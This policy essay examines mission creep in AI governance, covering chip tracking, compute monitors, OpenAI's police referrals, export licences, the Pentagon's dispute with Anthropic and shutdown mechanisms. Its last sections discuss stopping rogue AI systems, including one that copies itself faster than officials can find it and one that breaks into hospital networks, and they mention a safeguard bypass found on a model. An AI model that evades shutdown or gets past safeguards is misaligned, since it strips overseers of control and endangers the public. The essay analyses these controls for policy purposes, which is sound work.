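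Nvidia announced the change openly, so it isn't creep in Koops's narrow sense, but it still shows the risk of reusing a tool instead of building one for the new purpose. An export officer needs to know which country a chip is in, but the maintenance software continuously recorded power use, how busy each chip was, its memory traffic and the health of its connections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Together, these readings can show when a customer trains a model and roughly how large the effort is. Unless Nvidia separates the two functions, a rule about smuggling will give it a detailed view of its customers' work.

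Nvidia has published the code for the part of the software that runs on customers' machines, so customers can check what data it sends, but not what happens to the data afterwards. People who rent chips from a neocloud may not know that the software is there.

### Congress, Nvidia and China

Congress is close to making location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that the most powerful kinds of AI chips can be accounted for after export, through either location tracking or inventory checks. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defence bill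 every year for more than half a century, although it had yet to vote on this one.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a list of options that includes periodic on-site audits, as well as a deadline of one year after enactment. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence, and wants surprise inspections like those at nuclear sites.

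The choice of method also affects mission creep. Software removes the practical limit on the number of checks, while expanding in-person inspections requires hiring people, which somebody has to approve. An inspector may also notice more on one visit than a signal would reveal. Whichever method the department picks, the final Act needs a sentence that bars any other use of the data, including seizure by a court. Germany's parliament added such a sentence to its lorry toll law.

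The industry has been inconsistent about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its own tool makes the association's doubts harder to believe.

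China treated chip tracking as a threat before any American law required it. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning against adding them. It later told Wccftech that neither it nor anyone else could disable its chips remotely. The regulator had little reason to take an American company's word, just as the Red Crescent workers in Syria had little reason to trust Palantir's limits.

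*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for building location checks into AI chips. If sellers can prove where their chips are, the US government has less reason to extend export controls to every country smugglers might pass through. The paper also warns that careless designs could help governments spy on their citizens.

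Some of the other benefits they list raise concerns about mission creep. Chip companies could use the same mechanisms to enforce their own sales terms, for example by catching customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips. O'Gara and colleagues also favour flexible mechanisms, because researchers can't predict which policies governments will want. Flexibility saves time when a new danger appears, since redesigning a chip takes years. But it also removes much of the accidental friction, because officials can adopt a new use without asking anyone to build anything.

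### Which workload reports reveal least

Regulators need workload reports, not just location checks, to learn what a chip is doing. These reports describe how much computing a customer uses or what kind of work the customer is doing. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 required developers to report training above 10^26.

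A cloud provider can estimate the number of operations in a training run from its bills. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format long standard for training, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations therefore takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 3,900 chips running for 30 days, and 10^26 takes at least 28 million chip-hours. Real training runs need more chip-hours because they never reach a chip's top speed.

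| Report | What the regulator learns | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Power use of the whole data centre | Whether a large computing cluster may be running | Almost nothing about individual customers |
| Whether a customer has passed a threshold | Whom to ask about a large training run | That the customer is among the biggest |
| Chip-hours per customer | How much computing each one used | Growth, spending and slowdowns |
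| Number of chips linked together | Whether the cluster could train a large model | Plans for future models |
| Continuous readings of power, memory and network traffic | Whether the work looks like training | When runs start, fail and restart |
| Training data and methods | Whether the developer followed rules about them | Trade secrets |

Power use reveals the least of any measurement, but it is also the weakest evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Continuous readings work much better. Software trained on them identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

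For most purposes, the best compromise is for the provider to give the regulator a yes-or-no answer on whether computing use exceeds a threshold. The provider can determine this from billing records it already keeps, so nobody has to install a new sensor, and the regulator never receives the underlying numbers. If the regulator also needs to know whether the work was training, the provider can run the classifying software itself and share only the result.

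Chips could eventually count their own operations, which would help monitor computing that doesn't involve a cloud provider. The H100 already has counters that could do this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

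### Customer checks

A provider can add up a customer's chip-hours only if it knows who the customer is. Banks face the same problem with money launderers, so "know your customer" rules require them to verify identities. Similar rules for computing would require cloud providers to record who owns a customer company, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari describes a narrower proposal that providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

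To comply with a new US rule, data centres abroad must find out where their customers are headquartered. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that since 19 November 2026 these data centres have needed a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points used in earlier export rules, under which an H100 scores about 15,800, the limit is roughly 760 chips.

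According to the same article, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over a list of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates chips to them. The list may help Nvidia detect forbidden customers. Nvidia, which has too few chips to meet demand, also learns from it who wants them and how much capacity they need. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so neoclouds have no stated purpose to cite if it uses the lists for something else. That makes the lists more prone to mission creep than the tracking software, which Nvidia did announce. A designer could avoid the problem by having the neocloud compare its customers with an official list of restricted companies and report only the matches.

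### Passing conversations to the police

AI companies scan conversations to enforce their own rules, which forbid uses such as planning violence or making child abuse images. Software flags a conversation, an employee may read it, and the company can close the account. In August 2025, OpenAI said in a blog post that a small team reviewed the chats of ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might tell the police if the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not reporting users at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

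That exception shrank within three weeks. In September, after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who were considering suicide, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

A larger change followed a mass shooting on 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* then revealed that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence and closed the account in June 2025. About a dozen employees had discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided it didn't meet the standard of a credible and imminent threat.

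Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives and raised the possibility of new legislation. Later that month the company told them it had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method or a time. It said it would have reported the attacker's account under the new criteria. It also brought in outside specialists to help with hard cases, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, as the attacker had.

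Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the attacker from earlier mental-health calls and had once removed guns from the home. A warning from OpenAI eight months before the attack might still have led them to look at the attacker again, but the high threshold for reporting ruled it out.

Legal duties to report remain narrow. American law lets online services give the police a user's communications in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not generally require them to. They must report child abuse images they find, but need not look for them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, though lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators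 to refer suicidal users to crisis services, not to the police.

### Creep or original purpose

Defenders of these reports argue that they serve the scanning's original purpose. OpenAI looked for violent plans to prevent violence, and closing an account does little to prevent it if the user then buys a gun. Many American states expect psychotherapists to warn the potential victim or the police when a patient makes a serious threat. OpenAI also announced its policy six months before the shooting, so the change does not fit Koops's definition, which covers only changes that were not properly acknowledged.

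The opposing view is that users agreed to let a company enforce its terms of service, with the loss of an account as the worst penalty, but did not agree to be reported to the police, who can search their homes. Few of the people affected will have read the announcement, which appeared partway through a long post about mental health. Scanning everyone's conversations also resembles the searches that usually require a judge's approval, except that a private company runs it.

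On balance, reporting an imminent threat to someone's life is close enough to the original purpose. Naarttijärvi's term "safeguard rollback" better describes the loosening of the criteria, since the protection weakened while the aim stayed the same. The loosening was also predictable, because a high threshold was certain to draw the complaint that it would one day let a killer go unreported, and OpenAI had no answer ready when that complaint came.

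The threshold for referring users to the police matters because the software scans so many people. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Suppose that one in a million, or 800 people, is planning violence, and that the software catches them all but also wrongly flags one user in 10,000. Reviewers then have to find those 800 among about 80,800 flagged people, and loosening the criteria sends more of the other 80,000 to the police. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If it dropped what is left of its exception for suicide, as many as 1.2 million people a week could be considered for a police visit.

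Friction would also affect the two groups differently. Someone who plans an attack carefully can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, on a home computer that no company scans. The people still being scanned would then be those who are impulsive, unwell or joking. Some of them are dangerous, so the scan has some use, but the number of reports will be a poor measure of how many attackers it finds.

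Stored conversations can be used for other purposes too. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted within 30 days. The order lasted until September. That October *Forbes* reported on a warrant in which investigators asked OpenAI to identify a suspect from two harmless prompts he had described to an undercover agent. Flagged conversations are especially exposed because companies keep them longer. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to keep them for up to two years.

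A law could require AI companies to report credible threats to life to the police and forbid them to volunteer anything less serious, so that scans for threats couldn't be extended to drug use or immigration status. Companies could also add per-use friction by having two reviewers, one of them from outside the company, agree on each report within hours. They could publish how many people they reported and how often the police found a real threat.

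Some monitoring doesn't need private conversations. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) want to detect AI systems that slip out of human control, and one of their three preferred sources is chat logs that users have chosen to publish. Another source they rate highly is network traffic to the companies that run the models. This is riskier because it could show who uses AI and when, though not what anyone typed.

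### An agent whose owner nobody can look up

If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as shopping on a person's behalf, commits fraud, the victim has to find out who is responsible. The simplest solution is a public register of owners, but this would also let every shop and platform track those owners. A Chinese national system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, instead splits the information linking an agent to its owner among government bodies, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). Two of the paper's four authors work for bodies that run the system.

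A person first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry passes a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under the national planning agency. The center links that number to the person's agents and gives each agent a credential. When an agent contacts a business that demands accountability, it uses the credential to prove that it belongs to a verified person, without revealing who.

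| Organisation | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and the owner's identity |
| State Information Center | Reference number and the agents linked to it |
| The business dealing with the agent | Proof that a verified owner exists |

To trace an agent, a legal authority must order the center to disclose the reference number, then order the ministry to say whose it is. Only the authority receives both pieces of information. The reference number is also useless elsewhere, because the ministry issues a different one for each service. He et al. argue that involving two agencies makes improper tracing easier to detect, because both keep a record of it.

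They acknowledge that the separation is institutional, so no mathematical barrier prevents a trace that officials have ordered improperly, and a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. The center can also link all of one person's agents to each other, even without knowing that person's name. Businesses keep the proofs they receive, so a later trace can expose a long history of an agent's dealings.

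The choice of agencies is another weakness. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police and already holds the identity half, so police who want to trace an agent need only the State Information Center's cooperation. The center's role resembles that of the American phone company in a wiretap, but the center is part of the same government as the police and has even less freedom to refuse. As with the Clipper chip's two key-holders, once both agencies cooperate, tracing 10,000 agents is not much harder than tracing one.

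He and colleagues say nobody should deploy a system like theirs unless courts can be shown to restrain the authority that does the tracing. They leave open whether China meets this condition. They also note that registration is voluntary under current law, and that the assessment would have to be redone if registration became compulsory. Businesses could make it compulsory in practice by refusing to deal with unregistered agents.

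### A worked design for a compute monitor

Splitting knowledge between organisations works better when one of them is outside the government. The following design applies this to a monitor that a legislature might order cloud providers to run. The monitor's only purpose is to alert a regulator when a customer may have used enough computing to train a model with 10^26 operations. The numbers are illustrative.

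| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What does it collect? | Each customer's chip-hours over the past 180 days, from the provider's billing records |
| What does the regulator receive? | A code number, the month, and whether the customer has reached a quarter, half or all of the threshold |
| How long do the data last? | The provider drops each day's count from the monitor after 180 days; the regulator deletes a report after 90 days unless it has opened an inquiry |
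| Who must act to name a customer? | A judge approves the request, and an employee of the provider checks the approval and supplies the name |
| What would a new purpose take? | A new Act, and new software that the provider, the regulator and an independent auditor have all signed |

The first report comes at a quarter of the threshold because customers may split their work among providers. Someone who divides a training run among four providers must place at least a quarter of it with one of them. The lower trigger also covers more customers. A quarter of the threshold is about 7 million chip-hours, which 1,600 H100s running without a break would use in 180 days, and many customers of that size will not be splitting a training run. The regulator sees customers only as code numbers unless it persuades a judge that it needs a name. The code numbers protect the largest developers less well,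 since an official could probably guess who they are.

The regulator may ask for no more than 40 customer names a year, and a request for ten names counts as ten. The judge can take a few days to decide on a request because naming a customer is rarely urgent. The auditor keeps a log of requests for five years, much longer than anyone keeps the reports.

The regulator may raise the threshold on its own but needs a new Act to lower it. Even a fixed threshold brings more customers under monitoring over time. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and a developer growing at that rate would go from a sixteenth of the threshold to the full threshold in two years. The Act therefore limits the monitor to 50 customers at a time. If more than 50 qualify, the threshold rises automatically until legislators decide otherwise.

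The monitor does not record locations. An export authority that wants them has to run a separate check and may not combine the two sets of records. The Act also bars courts and other agencies from obtaining the monitor's reports for any other purpose. The Act can't protect the billing records on which those reports are based. Providers need those records anyway, and a court could already demand them, so the monitor is designed not to add detail to them.

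The monitor would miss companies that run their own data centres, because they have no cloud provider to do the counting. The legislature could require those companies to declare their chip-hours and let inspectors compare the declarations with the electricity meter. The meter can show that a company claiming to have run 2,000 chips used enough power for 40,000, though it can't prove what the chips were doing.

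## Keeping AI licences to their purpose

The monitor described above can only show a regulator what a company is doing, whereas a licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without an official's permission. That permission is worth money to the applicant, so the official can ask for something in return, even if it has little to do with the reason for the licence.

A longer licence application burdens the company rather than the official who might misuse the licence. That official usually gains from delay, because a company that is losing sales will give up more to end the wait. Friction works better in a search system, where an FBI agent has to write the justification for a search and a longer form therefore burdens the person it is meant to restrain.

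Suppose, for example, that a licence is worth $100 million to a company. If officials can refuse it for any reason and no court will hear a complaint, the company will accept any condition that costs it less than $100 million. Now suppose the company can sue over an improper condition. It has an 80 per cent chance of winning the licence and otherwise gets nothing, the delay reduces the licence's value by $30 million, and its lawyers cost $5 million. Suing is worth 0.8 × (100 − 30) − 5, or $51 million, so the company will accept only conditions that cost less than $49 million. If a faster court cuts the cost of delay to $10 million, that $49 million limit falls to $33 million.

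American law already limits the conditions that officials can attach to building permits. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed, provided that the family let the public walk across their strip of beach, because it said the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a path for people already on the beach does nothing for people on the road, and it likened a condition with no link to the permit's purpose to extortion. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the harm the building would do. These tests protect landowners, so they may not help a chip exporter, but a legislature could write both requirements into an AI licensing law.

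### Chip licences and the government's share

The export licence is the most important AI licence in the United States. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require one for goods that could strengthen a foreign military or whose sale would harm American foreign policy. In 2022 it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that China could use them to modernise its armed forces.

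In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, its weaker chip for China. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for the licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation setting out the requirement.

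The arrangement had two legal problems. The 2018 Act bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the cost of the services the exporter used. A charge set as a share of revenue has the same fault. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, and that chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan are not exports from an American state.

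It was also hard to get these arguments before a judge. The 2018 Act exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, and Nvidia, which had the best claim to sue, wanted the licences.

The next version had a firmer legal basis because it taxed imports, and the constitutional ban covers only exports. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions that included testing in the United States. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, faced a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States before going on to China. The ban on fees had therefore changed how the government collected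 the money without stopping it. This is a kind of displacement, although the new charge was at least public.

The administration defended these sales on both commercial and strategic grounds. Trump called the H20 obsolete and thought the country should get something for releasing it. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that selling China older American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

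Critics replied that if the chips endanger national security, a payment doesn't make them safer, and if they don't, the exporter shouldn't need a licence. This oversimplifies a little, because risk comes in degrees and a government may reasonably accept a small one for a large benefit. But whoever weighs the risk should have no interest in the proceeds. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. This doesn't show that the revenue was his motive, but it does show that a licence can drift from its purpose by becoming too easy to get as well as too hard.

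China limited the trade more than American law did. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put their allowances at up to 100,000 chips each. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the American government earned about $600 million from these sales. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

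### A security label in a contract dispute

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, raises the same question about a different power. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

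Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth designated it under two laws, from 2010 and 2018. The designation works like a licence refusal because it shuts a company out of military systems, even as a subcontractor. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

The government argues that armed forces can't rely on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.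 Anthropic says it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that Claude is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The 2010 law contains several restraints a designer might choose for a licence. The secretary must find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and must tell Congress which measures he considered. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

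In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin examined how these had worked. Hegseth's finding repeated the words of the statute, and his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no alternatives. Michael, not the intelligence office, wrote the risk assessment, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Lin set the designation aside on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

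A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so Anthropic's role in shaping what each new version of Claude will do was enough. It also found no link between the exclusion and the company's views on AI regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of studying each use of Claude. They also treated any error in skipping advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond.

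Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade body that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercion.

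The 2018 designation remained in force as of November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October.

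Whether this counts as mission creep depends on which judges are right about the 2018 law. Even on the majority's reading, the Pentagon used a security power to settle a dispute over contract terms, when it could have stopped buying Claude under its ordinary purchasing rules. The two rulings also show how much a definition matters. The secretary could choose between two laws and needed to win in court under only one, so the term "adversary" in one law didn't stop him from using the other, which covered "any person".

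### Registration and incident reports

Registration gives officials less to bargain with than licensing does, because a company only has to file information before carrying on. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes this approach from 1 January 2027. It mainly covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. They must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and help fund that office.

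Two powers could turn such a register into a licence. The first is the power to reject a filing as inadequate, if a company may not operate without an accepted one. The second is the power to add questions by regulation. The New York office can write its own rules, so it could follow a question about safety testing with one about hiring or political content without a vote by legislators.

The limits on reusing the reports are weaker than those on publishing them. New York's legislators modelled their final text on a 2025 California law, which exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But Californian officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or any "appropriate" state agency, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. Neither state seems to limit what recipients may do with them.

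A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks is a better model. It lists the purposes for which the government may use a company's incident report and, with narrow exceptions, bars regulators from using the report to take action against that company. Companies also report more fully because they are less afraid of what they disclose. The drawback is that a regulator who learns of negligence from a report has to prove it with other evidence.

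### Six restraints on the licensor

Each of the following measures puts a burden on the official instead of the applicant.

| Restraint | What it requires of the official | How the official might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of grounds for refusal | Fit every condition under a listed ground | Stretch a vague ground such as "security" |
| Written reasons | Explain the condition and the alternatives | Copy the words of the statute |
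| Deadline, then automatic grant | Decide in time | Refuse on the last day, or keep asking for more information |
| Judicial review | Defend the decision to an outsider | Rely on delay, or on the applicant's fear of suing |
| Ban on fees above cost | Show what the work cost | Collect the money as a tariff or a "voluntary" payment |
| Sunset clause | Win a new vote | Renew it without discussion |

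The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 combines most of them for ordinary business licences. Authorities must publish objective criteria in advance and give full reasons for a refusal, which the applicant can challenge in court. If they miss the deadline for a decision, the applicant normally gets the licence. Fees may not exceed the cost of the procedure.

The fee rule proved strict in practice. Westminster council in London charged £29,102 for a sex-shop licence in 2011–12, of which £2,667 covered handling the application. The rest paid for policing the licensing system, and the council refunded it to anyone it turned down. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that applicants should not have to pay that part when they applied, even if it was refundable. A rule like this works well because a judge can compare the fee with the cost of handling the application, without deciding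 what anyone intended.

Automatic grants are riskier for AI than for shops, because a missed deadline could allow the release of a dangerous model. Deadlines can also make officials careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that medicines the US drug regulator approved shortly before its deadlines had more safety problems later, although the regulator disputed the finding. A safer rule would send the application to a judge or an independent panel when the deadline passes. An official who delayed would still lose control of the decision, but nobody would get a licence by default.

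A sunset clause should end a licence condition, or the official's power to impose it, but leave licences already granted in force. If the licence itself expires every year, the licensor can bargain again every year, and the licensee is under more pressure if the chips stop working without a renewal. Lawmakers must also check what can continue after the deadline, as Section 702 collection did.

### One new condition, step by step

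Suppose a country licenses the training of very large AI models. The law's purpose is to prevent catastrophic misuse, and it lists three grounds for refusing a licence or attaching conditions: a failed safety test, poor protection against theft of the model, and false information. The minister now wants every licensee to build its next data centre in the country, both because he says foreign sites are harder to guard and because he wants the jobs.

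Theft is one of the three grounds on the closed list, so the minister can still make a case, but he has to argue about theft and leave out the jobs. If the list had included "the national interest", he wouldn't have needed an argument.

He must then publish his reasons before the condition takes effect. The law requires him to name at least two alternatives and say why each would fail, so that the reasons aren't boilerplate like those in the Anthropic case. One obvious alternative is a security standard that applies to any site, at home or abroad. The assessment must come from security staff who don't negotiate with the company. Suppose they find that two of the company's foreign sites are badly guarded and the other five are as safe as any at home.

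The minister has 60 days to decide and may pause this period once to ask for information. If he doesn't decide in time, the application goes to an independent panel. This prevents him from withholding the licence until the company announces a new factory, though he can still make the factory a condition of the licence on the last day.

If the licence is worth far more than the data centre, the company may prefer to build the data centre and stay friendly with the minister rather than sue. The law therefore also lets competitors and an independent public advocate bring the case. While the case is pending, the company can train its model unless the judge finds a specific danger. Using the tests from the building-permit cases, the judge would probably strike out the general condition and uphold a narrower one that bars the company from storing the model at the two weak sites until it has repaired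 them.

The limit on fees hasn't mattered so far, but it would if the minister offered to drop the condition in exchange for $200 million towards a national AI fund. Handling the application cost perhaps $300,000, so the judge could reject that offer without hearing any evidence about security.

The narrower condition lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. By then the company has probably repaired the sites, and the licence continues.

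None of these steps applies if the minister never imposes a condition. He could mention to an applicant over lunch that he admires companies that build at home, and the applicant could announce a data centre the following week. Nvidia's first revenue share also began as an agreement, with no published rule to challenge. The law can make this harder by requiring both sides to publish every promise an applicant makes while its application is open, and by making promises outside the listed grounds unenforceable. The company might still keep such a promise to please the minister, but he could not revoke its licence for breaking it.

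## Limiting shutdown mechanisms without making them useless

The restraints on licensing all take time, because an official has to write out reasons or defend them to a judge. A shutdown can't always wait for that, since an AI system that is breaking into hospital networks, for example, does more damage every hour. But if one official can stop a system within minutes, they can just as quickly use that power against a company that has annoyed the government.

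A government can shut down an AI model quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department had probably used its power to impose an export licence requirement by letter without public consultation, as it had earlier done to block chip sales to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

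David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, and that the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

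HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) records that the government let some vetted users back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. No legislature had required such tests, though they may be a good idea. Anthropic made the promise after an order with no end date had kept its best models off the market for 18 days.

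### Ways to stop an AI system

The stop was easy because Anthropic obeyed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what the government could do if nobody at the company was willing or able to act. US authorities have no quick legal way to cut a data centre's electricity. They would also have to find the right building, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A court could order the data centre's operator to act, but that takes time too. None of this helps if the system can copy itself to other machines faster than officials can find it.

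Other proposals build the shutdown mechanism into the chips. In 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a chip with an "operating licence". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that the chip would not run without valid authorisation. A similar 2024 proposal, quoted on Slashdot, would have a regulator renew each licence periodically. Chips with expired licences would stop or slow down.

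FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would apply more complicated rules to the chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and permanently disable the chip. The rules are software, so the same hardware could limit the size of training runs one year and check what data developers use the next.

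| Mechanism | What stops the system | What can go wrong in an emergency | What a new use would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | The company switches off its model | Copies are running on machines it doesn't control | Another order |
| Order to a data centre | The operator shuts down the machines | Nobody knows which data centre to call | Another order |
| Remote disabling | A signed command turns off the chips | The command doesn't reach them | Another command |
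| Expiring chip licence | The chips stop when nobody renews it | The current licence has weeks to run | A new condition for renewal |
| FlexHEG | The secure processor blocks the chip | The chip hasn't loaded the new rule | A software update |

Controls built into the chips are also the least developed. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that controls installed in a data centre, including switches that turn off its chips, faced no technical obstacle. They gave mechanisms inside the chips their lowest rating, which covers ideas without working prototypes.

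### Rules that an update can change

A simple off switch can do only one thing, even when misused. A programmable control carries the greatest risk of mission creep because a single update can give every chip a new function. The FlexHEG proposal already lists uses beyond safety. For example, the chips could withhold a trained model until its developer had shared it with the other parties to a treaty, or with investors. The investor condition would use a safeguard against catastrophe to enforce contracts.

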